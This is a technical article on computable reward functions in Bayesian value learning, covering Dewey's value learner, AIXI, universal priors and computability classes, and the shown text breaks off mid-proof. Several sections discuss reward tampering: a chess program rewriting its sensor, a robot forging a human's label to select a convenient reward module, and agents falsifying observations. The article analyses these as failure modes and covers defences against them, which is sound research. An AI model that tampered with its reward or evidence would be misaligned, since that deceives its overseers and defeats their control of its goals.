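# Computable reward functions in Bayesian value learning

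## Agents that learn which reward function to serve

In Bayesian value learning, an artificial agent starts without knowing what it should pursue. Its designers give it a set of candidate goals with a probability for each, and the agent revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. Most formal treatments express each candidate goal as a reward function or a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to what the agent has done and seen, with higher numbers being better. The designers must decide which rules to include as candidates. One option, from the mathematical theory of universal artificial intelligence, is to include every rule that a computer program could carry out.

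This approach responds to the worry that people find it hard to write down what they want. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) called coding values directly into an agent "a very challenging task" in which mistakes could do serious harm. He compared the alternative, learning values during development, to the way human children acquire theirs. His credited sources for this suggestion include *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), a short conference paper that introduced the term "value learners" for such agents and gave a formula for them.

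### Where the reward comes from

At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever reaches the agent's sensors. Both are appended to the history, which after $t$ steps is $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_t e_t$, where $a$ stands for actions and $e$ for percepts. The percepts depend on a state of the world that the agent never observes directly. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) uses this notation for agents whose next action may depend on the entire history.

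In reinforcement learning, an agent receives numerical rewards from outside, as part of its percepts, and acts to maximize their expected total, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the weakness of this setup with a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will find that it can alter its own sensor to report 1 whatever happens on the board. Researchers call this wireheading.

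A utility agent has no such incentive, because its calculation doesn't include the reward signal. It has a fixed function that scores states of the world or whole histories, and it picks the action whose consequences score best on average. But a person has to write that function, which is easy for chess and very hard for a goal like making people happy. The function also has to work on the agent's internal representation of the world, which the designers may be unable to read if it is inside a neural network.

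Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring defined a compact agent of this sort in the 2011 proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence*. The agent assigns a prior weight $\rho(q)$ to every program $q$ that might be generating its universe and discards programs whose output disagrees with the history. A utility function $u$ gives each history a value between 0 and 1, and a horizon function $w$ sets how much each future step counts. The value of a history is its discounted utility plus the value of the best action available from there. The value of an action is the average, over the possible next observations, of the value of the resulting history. Together, $\rho$, $u$ and $w$ determine everything the agent does. The agent is a reinforcement learner when $u$ returns the reward contained in the latest observation.

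### Dewey's value learner

Dewey kept this machinery and gave up the single $u$. In the passage that LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a wiki entry on an online forum, reproduces from his paper, he proposed to give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability distribution over the pool that depends on the history. In slightly simplified notation, the agent with history $h$ chooses the action

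$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h'} P_1(h' \mid h, a) \sum_{U} P_2(U \mid h')\, U(h').$$

$U(h')$ is the score that one candidate utility function gives to $h'$, a complete history up to the end of the agent's working life. $P_2(U \mid h')$ is the probability that $U$ is the right function, given everything in $h'$. The inner sum averages all the candidates' scores, weighted by those probabilities. $P_1(h' \mid h, a)$ is the agent's estimate of the probability that $h'$ will occur if it now takes action $a$. The outer sum uses these estimates to average over possible futures, and $\arg\max$ picks the action with the highest result.

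Because $P_2$ depends on $h'$ and not on $h$, the agent scores each imagined future with the beliefs it would hold at the end of that future, including whatever it would have learned along the way. This gives it a reason to ask questions. If it scored every future by its present beliefs about $U$, an answer from its owner would not change the sum, so the agent would gain nothing by asking.

Formally, a value learner is a utility agent whose utility function is the inner sum, the probability-weighted average of the pool. This sum is a fixed function of the complete history, and only the agent's information changes over time. A comment in the forum discussion *value learners and wireheading* describes Dewey's agent as having "a mutable value system", which is a natural but slightly misleading description. The advantage for the designer is being able to write a pool and a rule for reading evidence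 instead of one finished utility function. The rule is required because Dewey's claim that a value learner could learn any initially unknown utility function was conditional on its makers specifying what counts as evidence about that function.

All these agents contain a part that takes a history or a model of the world and returns a reward. This part is the agent's reward module, and the function it implements is the agent's reward function. In a reinforcement learner, the module simply copies a number out of the percept. A value learner has a pool of candidate modules, each with a weight. A reward module scores one step at a time, whereas Dewey's $U$ scores a whole history, but the discounted sum of a module's rewards over a history is also a utility function.

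"Reward module" is a working name; most authors write "reward function" or "utility function" and don't name the component. Its closest equivalent is the reward predictor in Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, which learns a reward function from data that a human provides. They mostly treat the predictor as a separate module, perhaps with its own neural network, because an engineer can then attach it to nearly any reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also warn that this separation may lead the agent to learn to outsmart the predictor instead of doing what the human wants, and that an agent that improves itself will probably not improve its predictor too. They mention the special case of a single Bayesian reasoner that does the work of both agent and predictor, which is the arrangement in Dewey's formula.

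### Programs, complexity and AIXI

Limiting the pool to modules that a program can implement requires two terms from the theory of computation. A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. A universal machine can imitate any other machine after reading an interpreter for that machine, which is a program of fixed length. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be a universal machine.

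The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine. A string of a million zeros has a low $K$ because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a $K$ close to a million, because it has no pattern that would allow a much shorter program. Rules can be measured the same way: "give a reward of 1 if the count is even" takes few bits, while a rule with a long list of exceptions takes many.

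The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, gives each hypothesis a weight of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity in bits, so every additional bit halves the weight. One motivation for this weight is that if you wrote a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular program of $n$ bits would be $2^{-n}$. Long programs therefore get much less weight than short ones, but never zero. A prior over reward functions built this way also depends on the choice of universal machine.

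AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, is the agent that results from joining this prior to reinforcement learning. It has no fixed idea of its environment. It takes all environments that a program can simulate, weights them by the universal prior, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and plans against the resulting mixture, $\xi$. For an agent that lives until step $m$, a forum post under the title *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* gives the formula, which in the present notation is

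$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; \xi(e_{k:m} \mid h, a_{k:m}).$$

The alternating sums and maxima describe ordinary planning, in which the agent averages over what it might see, assumes it will then choose its best reply, and so on to the end. The post then replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over the history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied the same generalization in detail in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and found that it raises an awkward question about hypotheses that predict only a finite part of the history, which some theorists have interpreted as a chance that the agent dies.

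In *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely from Google DeepMind that first appeared in June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write that AIXI treats "all computable dynamics and reward functions as hypotheses about the world", with the simpler ones exponentially more likely at the start. AIXI is still not a value learner, because its rewards arrive in its percepts and its hypotheses about reward functions are predictions of those rewards. It would tamper with the reward channel if it expected more reward from doing so. A value learner can use AIXI's hypothesis class and prior with a different objective, but it inherits the difficulty, which Genewein and colleagues stress, that AIXI is not computable and algorithms can only approximate it.

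### Three modules and a button

The arithmetic of learning a reward function fits in a small example. A robot sees a log of a button, with 1 for a press and 0 for a step without one. Its pool contains three reward modules. Module A pays 1 if the latest entry is a press, B pays 1 if the number of presses so far is even, and C pays 1 if that number is a multiple of three. In every other case they pay 0. Suppose that their shortest programs have 3, 5 and 8 bits. (Real programs on a real universal machine would be longer; only the differences matter here.)

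The unnormalized prior weights $2^{-3}$, $2^{-5}$ and $2^{-8}$ are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1. Dividing by the total of 41 gives probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2%.

The log is now 1, 1, 0, and a human who is right 90% of the time says "reward 1". B outputs 1 because the number of presses, two, is even. A outputs 0 because the latest entry is not a press, and C outputs 0 because two is not a multiple of three. If B is the right module, the human had a 90% chance of saying "reward 1". If A or C is right, she made a mistake, which had a 10% chance. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the matching chance, which changes the weights of A, B and C from 32 : 8 : 1 to 3.2 : 7.2 : 0.1.

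| Module | Code length | Prior | Reward on 1, 1, 0 | Chance of the label "1" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: latest entry is a press | 3 bits | 78% | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| B: even number of presses | 5 bits | 20% | 1 | 90% | 69% |
| C: multiple of three | 8 bits | 2% | 0 | 10% | 1% |

One label reversed the ranking of A and B. B's program is two bits longer than A's, so B started out a quarter as likely, but the label from a 90% reliable human multiplied its odds relative to A by nine. The label did not change the odds between A and C. Both modules assign a reward of 0 to this log, so A remains exactly 32 times as likely as C until the robot gets a label on a history where the two disagree.

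Now suppose that the robot controls the button and maximizes expected reward for the next step only. Pressing the button would make the log 1, 1, 0, 1, which A and C reward and B does not. Not pressing it would make the log 1, 1, 0, 0, which only B rewards. Before the label, pressing had an expected reward of about 0.80. After the label, the expected reward is 0.31 for pressing and 0.69 for not pressing, so the robot should not press.

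On average, the robot does better by waiting for the human's label, even though the label "1" lowered the value it can expect from 0.80 to 0.69. Under the prior, there was about a 26% chance of the label "1" and a 74% chance of the label "0". After a "0", the robot would have been nearly sure of A, and pressing would have been worth 0.97. Averaged over both labels, a robot that waits can expect 0.90, compared with 0.80 for one that does not. Dewey's formula captures this value of asking by conditioning on the future history.

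The scheme can go wrong if the robot in the same example can forge the label. If it still treats every label as coming from a 90% reliable human, its best plan is to forge a "0", become nearly sure of A, and press the button for an expected 0.97. It would have settled on the module that suited it without learning anything about the human. Armstrong named this problem motivated value selection, worked out when some types of agents face it, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

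Dewey partly answered this in a footnote, arguing that an agent whose probabilities obey the axioms cannot deliberately raise or lower the probability of any utility function by its actions. This holds when the label is honest. The probability of B rises to 69% after a "1" and falls to just under 3% after a "0", and the average of the two, weighted by the 26% and 74% chances of those labels, is the original 20%. It fails when the label is forged, because the robot's forecast (the label will certainly be "0") and its reading of the evidence (the label comes from a fairly reliable human) do not belong to one coherent probability distribution. The footnote is therefore correct, but its condition is demanding, because the agent has to model its own power over the evidence and discount the evidence accordingly.

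Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper addresses this mismatch for agents that learn a utility function from a reward signal. The agents have one distribution, $B$, for the reward they expect to observe and another, $C$, for the utility functions that might be true and the rewards these would produce. Without a constraint, the agent's average utility over the functions that fit the observed reward equals that reward, so the agent behaves like a reinforcement learner and has the same incentive to wirehead. Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only actions after which $B$ and $C$ predict the same rewards. In the button example, a forged "0" has probability 1 under $B$ and 0.74 under $C$, so the rule forbids the forgery. They prove that this rule removes the incentive to wirehead, but leave open how a designer should find a robust prior $C$ that agrees with $B$ when the reward has not been tampered with.

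### What goes into the pool

The robot cannot learn the right module if it was never a candidate. Suppose the human actually rewards change, so the correct module outputs 1 whenever the latest entry differs from the one before it. That module also outputs 1 on the log 1, 1, 0, and the human's label was correct. But the robot's pool doesn't include this module, so its prior is zero, and under Bayes' rule it stays at zero whatever the evidence. The robot therefore puts 69% on B and will go on dividing its belief among three wrong modules. Everitt and Hutter (2018) describe an engineering version of the same failure, in which the makers of a hypothetical reward predictor restrict it to a few parameters for efficiency. The predictor can represent only a few reward functions, and large volumes of training data do not make up for that.

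Dewey knew he had left this open. In the closing lines of his paper in the Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks volume, he called the design of probability distributions and model pools for utility functions "crucial and non-trivial". *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the value learning chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, raises much the same question of what prior a value learner should have, and over what kind of value functions.

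The obvious response to a pool that is too small is to enlarge it. The largest pool that a machine could use seems to be the one AIXI suggests, which contains every reward module that some program can implement. This includes A, B, C, the module that rewards change, and every other rule that can be stated precisely enough to code. But a list of all programs also includes some that run forever without returning a reward, and no general test can identify them, which raises the question of whether they should be in the pool too.

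## What it means for a reward function to be computable

A reward function is computable only if a total program, one that halts on every input, implements it, because a program that runs forever on some history returns no reward for it. This condition is enough for a reward module, which only has to read a finite history. But an agent with discounted rewards and no fixed last step produces an infinite history, which no program can finish reading before it returns a value. Utility functions on infinite histories therefore need a separate definition, which excludes far more functions.

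### Rewards for a single step

At step $t$, a reward module receives a history of $t$ actions and $t$ percepts. Its reward function is computable if a single program, given any finite history and any whole number $n$, returns a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of the reward. Modules A, B and C from the button example have computable reward functions because each only counts presses or reads the latest entry. Almost any rule that a person could write down in enough detail for someone else to apply is also computable.

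A reward function is not computable if no program can produce all of its rewards. For example, a reward function could be defined to give a reward of 1 at step $t$ if program number $t$ in a list of all programs eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever. Each reward is a definite number, but a program that returned all of them would decide, for any program, whether it halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

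The halting module is uncomputable only because its table of rewards is infinite. If the agent stops after a million steps, the rewards form a list of a million zeros and ones, and some program contains that list, even if nobody can tell which one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, similarly observe that for a fixed lifetime, a finite number of bits can encode the best policy, so it is computable however hard it is to find. If there are finitely many actions and percepts and every reward is a rational number, any assignment of rewards over a fixed number of steps is computable.

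The halting module is also only mildly uncomputable, because a program can approximate its reward from below. For step $t$, the program starts with a reward of 0, simulates program number $t$ one instruction at a time, and switches to 1 if the simulation halts. Its output never decreases and eventually reaches the right value, but while the output is 0, there is no general way to tell whether it will change. A function that can be approximated from below like this is lower semicomputable. The opposite module, which gives a reward of 1 if program number $t$ runs forever, can be approximated from above and is upper semicomputable. A function with both kinds of approximation is computable, because a program can run the two side by side until they are less than $2^{-n}$ apart. Wyeth and Hutter call such functions "estimable".

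Suppose a module goes through the list of programs in pairs of steps, giving a reward at the even step if the program halts and at the odd step if it runs forever. Its reward function has neither a rising nor a falling approximation. But the same simulation still produces guesses that converge to the right reward at every step, so the module is limit computable. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm. A user can stop it at any moment and take its current answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but the user never learns whether it has. They place the limit-computable functions at the highest level that an ordinary machine can approach. A module that gives a reward of 1 at step $t$ if program $t$ halts on every possible input is not even limit computable.

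### Utilities on infinite histories

For infinite histories, the standard definition comes from computable analysis, which studies what a machine can do with real numbers and infinite sequences. The definition uses a Type-2 machine, a Turing machine with an infinite input tape and an output tape on which it can only write forward. As *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) explains, the machine can't change what it has already written, so an observer can rely on the output written so far at any time.

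Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, apply this definition to reinforcement learning. In the terms used here, a utility function $U$ is computable if a Type-2 machine with the history $w$ on its input tape writes an endless list of fractions $q_0, q_1, q_2, \dots$ such that

$$|U(w) - q_n| \le 2^{-n} \quad \text{for every } n.$$

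The machine never stops, but it outputs each fraction after a finite time, with a guaranteed bound on its error. For example, $q_{10}$ is within a thousandth of the true utility.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to apply by hand. It uses two programs that take an initial part of a history and return a lower and an upper bound on the utility of every history that starts this way. $U$ is computable if both bounds converge to $U(w)$ as the initial part of $w$ grows. To get such bounds from a Type-2 machine, we run it for as many steps as the initial part has symbols, so that it can't read past the end, then subtract $2^{-n}$ from the last $q_n$ it wrote for the lower bound and add $2^{-n}$ for the upper. To get $q_n$ from the bounds, we read more of the history until they are at most $2^{-n}$ apart, then return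 the lower one.

Every computable utility function is continuous, which here means that a long enough initial part of a history fixes its utility to any chosen precision. The proof is short:

1. Let the machine run on a history $w$ until it writes $q_n$. This takes finitely many steps, so the machine has read only finitely many symbols, say the first $H$.
2. Take any other history $w'$ with the same first $H$ symbols. Up to this point the machine's run on $w'$ is identical, so it writes the same $q_n$.
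3. Both $U(w)$ and $U(w')$ are within $2^{-n}$ of that $q_n$, and therefore within $2 \cdot 2^{-n}$ of each other.
4. This works for every $n$, so a sufficiently long common beginning brings the two utilities as close together as anyone requires.

The proof depends on the write-once output tape. If the machine could correct $q_n$ after writing it, some symbol after the first $H$ might trigger a correction in one run but not the other. Limit computation allows such corrections, which is why limit-computable utility functions can be discontinuous.

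Continuity doesn't guarantee computability. Let $U$ add $2^{-t}$ for every step $t$ at which the agent presses the button and program number $t$ halts. The first $H$ steps determine this sum to within $2^{-H}$, so $U$ is continuous. But if the only press is at step $t$, the utility is $2^{-t}$ when program number $t$ halts and 0 when it doesn't, so a machine that could approximate $U$ closely enough would solve the halting problem. The machine lacks only information about which programs halt. *A topological view on algebraic computation models* (2016) states that every continuous function becomes computable if the machine can consult a suitable oracle, a source of answers that may not be computable. No oracle makes a discontinuous function computable, as Hoyrup and Rojas point out in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (2014), since even a machine with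 an oracle reads only finitely many symbols before it writes each output symbol.

### A horizon for every precision

In the proof above, $H$ depends on the history. The machine might need ten symbols to produce $q_n$ on one history and ten thousand on another. But if there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, a single $H$ is enough for all histories.

Suppose no such $H$ existed. Then for every length there would be an initial part of that length after which the machine had to read further before writing $q_n$. These initial parts form a tree with infinitely many nodes and finitely many branches at each node, so by Kőnig's lemma the tree contains an infinite path. This path is a history on which the machine reads forever and never writes $q_n$, which is impossible because a machine that computes $U$ writes every $q_n$ on every history.

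A program can also find this common horizon. Yang and colleagues give the search in a few lines of code. It starts with $H = 1$, runs the machine on every possible initial part of length $H$, and moves on to $H + 1$ if any run tries to read further. The tree argument guarantees that the search ends. The listing contains a slip: for a precision of $\varepsilon$, it sets the approximation number to $n = \log_2 \varepsilon$, which is negative for small $\varepsilon$. To keep the rewards of any two histories with the same first $H$ steps within $\varepsilon$ of each other, $n$ should be at least $\log_2(2/\varepsilon)$. The search is impractical because ten possible action–percept pairs and a horizon of 50 give $10^{50}$ initial parts to check. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) states the corresponding theorem for functions of real numbers on compact sets.

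With finitely many actions and percepts, a computable utility function must also be bounded. The machine writes the fraction $q_0$, which is within 1 of the utility, after reading at most some fixed number of symbols. There are finitely many initial parts of that length, so $q_0$ takes finitely many values. The utility therefore lies between the smallest of these values minus 1 and the largest plus 1.

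Both results can fail when there are infinitely many possible percepts. De Blanc allows any natural number as a percept, so a utility function that returns the first percept is computable and unbounded. A bounded function can also lack a common horizon. Let the first percept be a number $k$, and let the utility be 1 if the $k$-th percept after it is a press and 0 otherwise. A machine can compute this on every history, but it has to read $k$ further percepts, and $k$ has no maximum.

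### Discounted sums

The usual utility function in reinforcement learning, the discounted sum of a module's rewards, passes the test if the module is computable. Take a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ between 0 and 1. The total is $r_0 + 0.9\,r_1 + 0.81\,r_2 + \dots$, which can't exceed 10. After $H$ steps, all remaining rewards together can add at most

$$0.9^H + 0.9^{H+1} + \dots = \frac{0.9^H}{1 - 0.9} = 10 \times 0.9^H.$$

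The remainder after $H$ steps is below 0.01 once $0.9^H$ is below 0.001. This first happens at $H = 66$, when the remainder is at most 0.00955, so the first 66 rewards determine the total to within 0.01. If a program can only approximate these rewards, approximating each to within 0.00004 adds an error of at most 0.0004, which keeps the result within 0.01 of the true total. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same precision requires 917 steps.

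Yang and colleagues use this argument for simple reward machines, which are finite automata that process the history and output a reward at each transition. Module B is a simple reward machine with two states, one for an even number of presses and one for an odd number.

The discount weights must also have a computable sum. Leike and Hutter assume only that the weights are lower semicomputable and have a finite sum. The utility is then continuous, but there may be no program that computes how much weight remains after step $H$. For example, if the weight of step $t$ is $2^{-t}$ when program number $t$ halts and 0 otherwise, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has a utility equal to the sum of these weights, which no program can compute.

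### Conditions without a deadline

Discounting makes events in the far future count for almost nothing, but many simple conditions don't discount them. For example, let the utility be 1 if the log ever contains a press and 0 otherwise. This function is lower semicomputable, because a program can output 0 and switch to 1 when it reads a press. It isn't computable, because it is discontinuous at the log with no presses. However many zeros a machine has read, the next entry may be a press, changing the utility from 0 to 1. The opposite condition, that no press ever occurs, is upper semicomputable but not computable, for the same reason.

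The condition that presses occur infinitely often has neither kind of approximation. A rising approximation, if one existed, would have to exceed 1/2 after reading some finite part of the log that consists only of presses. If that part is instead followed by zeros forever, the true utility is 0, but the approximation is already above 1/2 and can't come down. A falling approximation fails for the same reason in reverse. On the log without presses, it would have to drop below 1/2 after some finite part. If only presses follow that part, the true utility is 1, but the approximation can't rise again.

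This condition is not limit computable either. Given any program that is supposed to converge to the right answer, we can build a log by feeding it presses until its output is above 1/2, then zeros until its output is below 1/2, then presses again, and so on. The output must cross 1/2 every time, because otherwise the program would give the wrong answer on a log that ends in only presses or only zeros. The complete log contains infinitely many presses, but the program's output keeps crossing 1/2 and so never converges to the right answer.

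| The utility is 1 if | What a program can do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| a press occurs in the first 100 steps | Read 100 entries and answer | Computable |
| a press occurs at some time | Show 0, switch to 1 at a press | Lower semicomputable only |
| no press ever occurs | Show 1, switch to 0 at a press | Upper semicomputable only |
| exactly one press occurs | Change its guess at most twice | Limit computable only |
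| presses occur infinitely often | Make guesses that may never settle | Not limit computable |

Wyeth and Hutter note that a lower semicomputable utility function is lower semicontinuous, so a change far along the history can sharply raise the utility but can't sharply lower it. Their extension of AIXI to general utility functions assumes full continuity, because without it an optimal policy may not exist.

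A designer can often find a computable substitute for a value such as "no press ever". Yang and colleagues examine one from a logic by Michael Littman and others, in which "eventually" expires with a fixed probability at every step. With a 10% chance of expiry, "a press eventually occurs" gets a utility of $0.9^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps before the first press. Yang and colleagues prove that all utility functions written in this logic are computable. However, the substitute differs from the original because it scores a press at step 5 far above a press at step 50.

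### Percepts and world models

These classifications assume that the module reads the raw log of an agent that never stops. If the agent stops at step 1,000, the module can check the finished log, so the condition requiring infinitely many presses becomes trivially false and every other condition in the table becomes computable. Other inputs change the classification in less obvious ways and also change what the agent has reason to do.

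De Blanc defines utility on sequences of percepts, and calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the people themselves. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) responds to a practical version of this problem. Ring and Orseau had argued that several types of agent whose utility depends on their observations would falsify those observations if they could.

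Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. From its history $h$ it first infers the most probable program for its environment,

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q),$$

where $\rho$ is again a prior over programs, usually one that favours short ones. It then scores what this model implies about the world:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, \lambda(h))\; u_{\lambda(h)}(h, z).$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, and $u_{\lambda(h)}(h, z)$ is the score of that history together with $h$. The designers can't refer directly to variables in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet, so they write a specification, such as a description of a particular person and of good health. An algorithm then looks for matching structures in the model.

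One of Hibbard's examples is a world with three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each 0 or 1. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is 1 if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was 1, and 0 otherwise, but with 1% probability it takes the opposite value. The agent observes $s$ and $v$, but it can also overwrite both observations with values of its choice. Its utility is 1 when it correctly names the current value of $r$, which it never observes.

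An agent rewarded for observing $s = 1$ could wirehead by overwriting that observation. With Hibbard's function, it has no reason to do this, because it would then have to estimate $r$ from old data, and the random flips would gradually make its estimate no better than chance. Hibbard proves that the agent will not tamper with its observations. He acknowledges that he has only examples, with no proof for a broad class of agents, and that an agent in a deterministic world would place no extra value on observations once it had learned an accurate model.

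Formally, $u$ is still a function of the history, so the definition of a computable reward stays the same. The difficulty is now finding the model. Hibbard notes that no known algorithm finds the most probable program. One can instead search a finite set, such as the programs no longer than the history, or use Markov decision processes or dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe the world by finitely many states and the probabilities of moving between them. He proves that $u$ is computable with these last two kinds of model, using a good approximation in place of the best model, as long as the matching algorithm always halts, even if it sometimes halts without a match.

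### Rewards that depend on everything a program will do

A world model is a program that determines the whole future, whereas a log records the future one entry at a time. Even with the program, however, no computable module can correctly return 1 for every world in which a press ever occurs and 0 for every other world. Suppose such a module existed. For any program $p$, we could write a world in which a hidden computer runs $p$, one instruction per step, and a press occurs if and only if $p$ halts. We could then use the module's reward for this world to determine whether $p$ halts, which no program can do for every $p$.

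Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, implies that no module can compute a reward that depends only on what a world program does, unless the reward is the same for all programs. Suppose a module assigns one reward to a program that never produces a percept and a different reward to some world $V$. For any program $p$, we can write a new program that runs $p$ without producing percepts and then, if $p$ halts, behaves exactly like $V$. If $p$ runs forever, the new program never produces a percept. The module's reward for the new program would therefore show whether $p$ halts, which would solve the halting problem.

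The theorem does not apply to a module that reads the program's code. Such a module can check whether the code is shorter than a thousand bits or contains a certain instruction. But it may then give different rewards to two programs for the same world, for example because one has a redundant line. A module that runs the program for a billion instructions and rewards any press it finds is also computable, but it has the same defect, since the slower of two programs for the same world may not reach the press in time.

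Programs that are certain to produce the next percept are easier to handle. The module can run any of them up to step 100 of the simulated world and see whether a press occurs at that step, and the answer won't depend on how the program is written. Reading the code wouldn't let it do much better. Hoyrup and Rojas cite a theorem of Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, and of Ceitin, that if a program always returns an answer, having its code is no better than running it for deciding a property of what it computes. The code can help when the task is only to confirm that a property holds, not to detect when it doesn't. Hoyrup and Rojas show that the useful extra information in the code then amounts to an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of what the program computes.

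The problem does not arise in worlds with finitely many states. The three variables in Hibbard's example have eight possible combinations of values. Without the random flips, seven of these form a cycle and the eighth, with all three variables at 0, repeats forever, so a program can determine from the starting state whether $r$ will be 1 infinitely often. With the flips, the world keeps returning to all eight combinations, and $r$ is 1 infinitely often with probability 1. For a module that had only an endless log of $r$, the same condition would not even be limit computable.

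Rice's theorem also explains why no general test can identify the reward programs that run forever on some history. There is also no general test to determine whether two reward programs always assign the same rewards. A designer can't get a pool of exactly the computable reward functions by testing a list of all programs one by one.

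## How to build a prior over computable reward functions

A Bayesian agent needs a weight for each reward function before it has any evidence. Most work on universal agents doesn't supply these weights, because it treats the environment as the only unknown. Hibbard's framework, for example, has weights only for environment programs and takes the utility function as given. Everitt and Hutter put a prior on utility functions, but they assume a finite or countable set of candidates and don't specify the weights. A designer who wants a prior over all computable reward functions therefore has to adapt one from the theory of prediction.

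### A fair coin for every history

The largest pool of modules that output 0 or 1 contains all functions from finite histories to {0,1}, computable or not. With finitely many actions and percepts, we can number the histories $h_1, h_2, h_3, \dots$, so each function corresponds to an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. Georg Cantor proved in 1891 that no list contains all such sequences, because a sequence that differs from the $n$th item in the $n$th place, for every $n$, is not on the list. The pool is therefore uncountable.

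No prior can give a positive probability to every function in an uncountable set. At most one function can have a probability above 1/2, at most two can have a probability above 1/3, and so on. Going through these thresholds in order would list every function with a positive probability, and by Cantor's argument this list leaves some functions out.

A prior can still spread its probability over the whole pool. The obvious way is to toss a fair coin for each history and use the result as the reward. Each single function has probability 0, but sets of functions can have positive probability (for instance, the functions that reward $h_1$ have probability 1/2 in total). This prior treats all functions alike, but an agent that uses it can't generalize.

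Suppose that a perfectly reliable human has labelled $n$ histories. The functions that agree with all $n$ labels have a total prior probability of $2^{-n}$. Those that also give a reward of 1 to some unlabelled history $h$ have a total of $2^{-(n+1)}$. The posterior probability that $h$ deserves a reward of 1 is therefore

$$\frac{2^{-(n+1)}}{2^{-n}} = \frac{1}{2},$$

whatever the labels were and however many the agent has seen. Noisy labels give the same result, since they depend only on the coins for the labelled histories. For the robot with the button, this is fatal. Its next log will be longer than every log so far, so unless a human has labelled that log in advance, the expected reward is 0.5 whether or not the robot presses.

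Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a finite version of this result. If all functions from a finite set of inputs to $k$ possible labels are equally likely, every learning algorithm mislabels an average of $(k-1)/k$ of the unseen inputs, the same as random guessing. They point out that someone with this prior who had seen a blue sky for a thousand years would think a green one just as likely tomorrow. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers 7-bit inputs, for which there are already $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, two-label functions. Averaged over all of them, no learner beats another, but both a neural network and a learner restricted to simple hypotheses beat chance when the target is simple.

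*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that No Free Lunch theorems assume random data are as likely as structured data. To learn anything, an agent needs a prior that favours some kind of structure. Unequal weights alone aren't enough. Lattimore and Hutter cite uneven priors with certain symmetries under which all algorithms still do equally well. They also prove that, under the universal prior, some algorithm does better than chance when the problem is large enough and only a fixed number of inputs remain unseen, a result they call "extremely weak". The proof needs only one structured function, which labels every input 1 and whose weight stays above a fixed positive number however many inputs there are.

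### Countable pools

Every program is a finite string of bits, so we can list all programs, shortest first. The computable reward functions are therefore countable, and a prior can give each a positive weight, such as $2^{-n}$ for the $n$-th function.

The functions definable in arithmetic are also countable, however, so countability doesn't single out the computable functions. Each function in this larger class has a formula, a finite string that defines it using whole numbers, addition, multiplication and phrases like "for every number" and "there is a number". The class includes the halting module, and even the module that gives reward 1 at step $t$ if program number $t$ halts on every input. A prior could give each of these functions a positive weight, for example one based on the length of its formula.

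A list of programs is more useful than a list of formulas for building the prior, because no machine can compute the rewards that all the formulas define. A machine can go through the list of programs, run each one on the current history and use any rewards it outputs. The length of each program's code then determines its weight in the prior.

If every string of bits were a program, and each program of $n$ bits had weight $2^{-n}$, the total weight would be infinite, because the $2^n$ strings of each length would add 1 to it. The standard solution is to use a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. The total weight is then the probability that a series of fair coin tosses begins with a valid program, so it can't exceed 1. A total below 1 is harmless, because Bayes' rule depends only on the ratios between weights.

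### Why no program can list the total programs

Ideally, the list would contain only total programs, and at least one for every computable reward function. Rice's theorem rules out finding them by testing, and a diagonal argument like Cantor's rules out generating such a list by any other algorithm.

Suppose that a program $L$ prints an endless list of total programs that includes at least one for every computable module paying 0 or 1. Let $f_n$ be the function that the $n$-th program on the list computes, and define a new module $g$ by

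$$g(h_n) = 1 - f_n(h_n).$$

1. $g$ is computable. Given a history, a program can find its number $n$, run $L$ until it has printed $n$ programs, run the last of these on $h_n$, and swap 0 and 1 in the result. Every step finishes, because the listed program is total.
2. $L$ should therefore list a program for $g$, say at place $m$, so that $g = f_m$.
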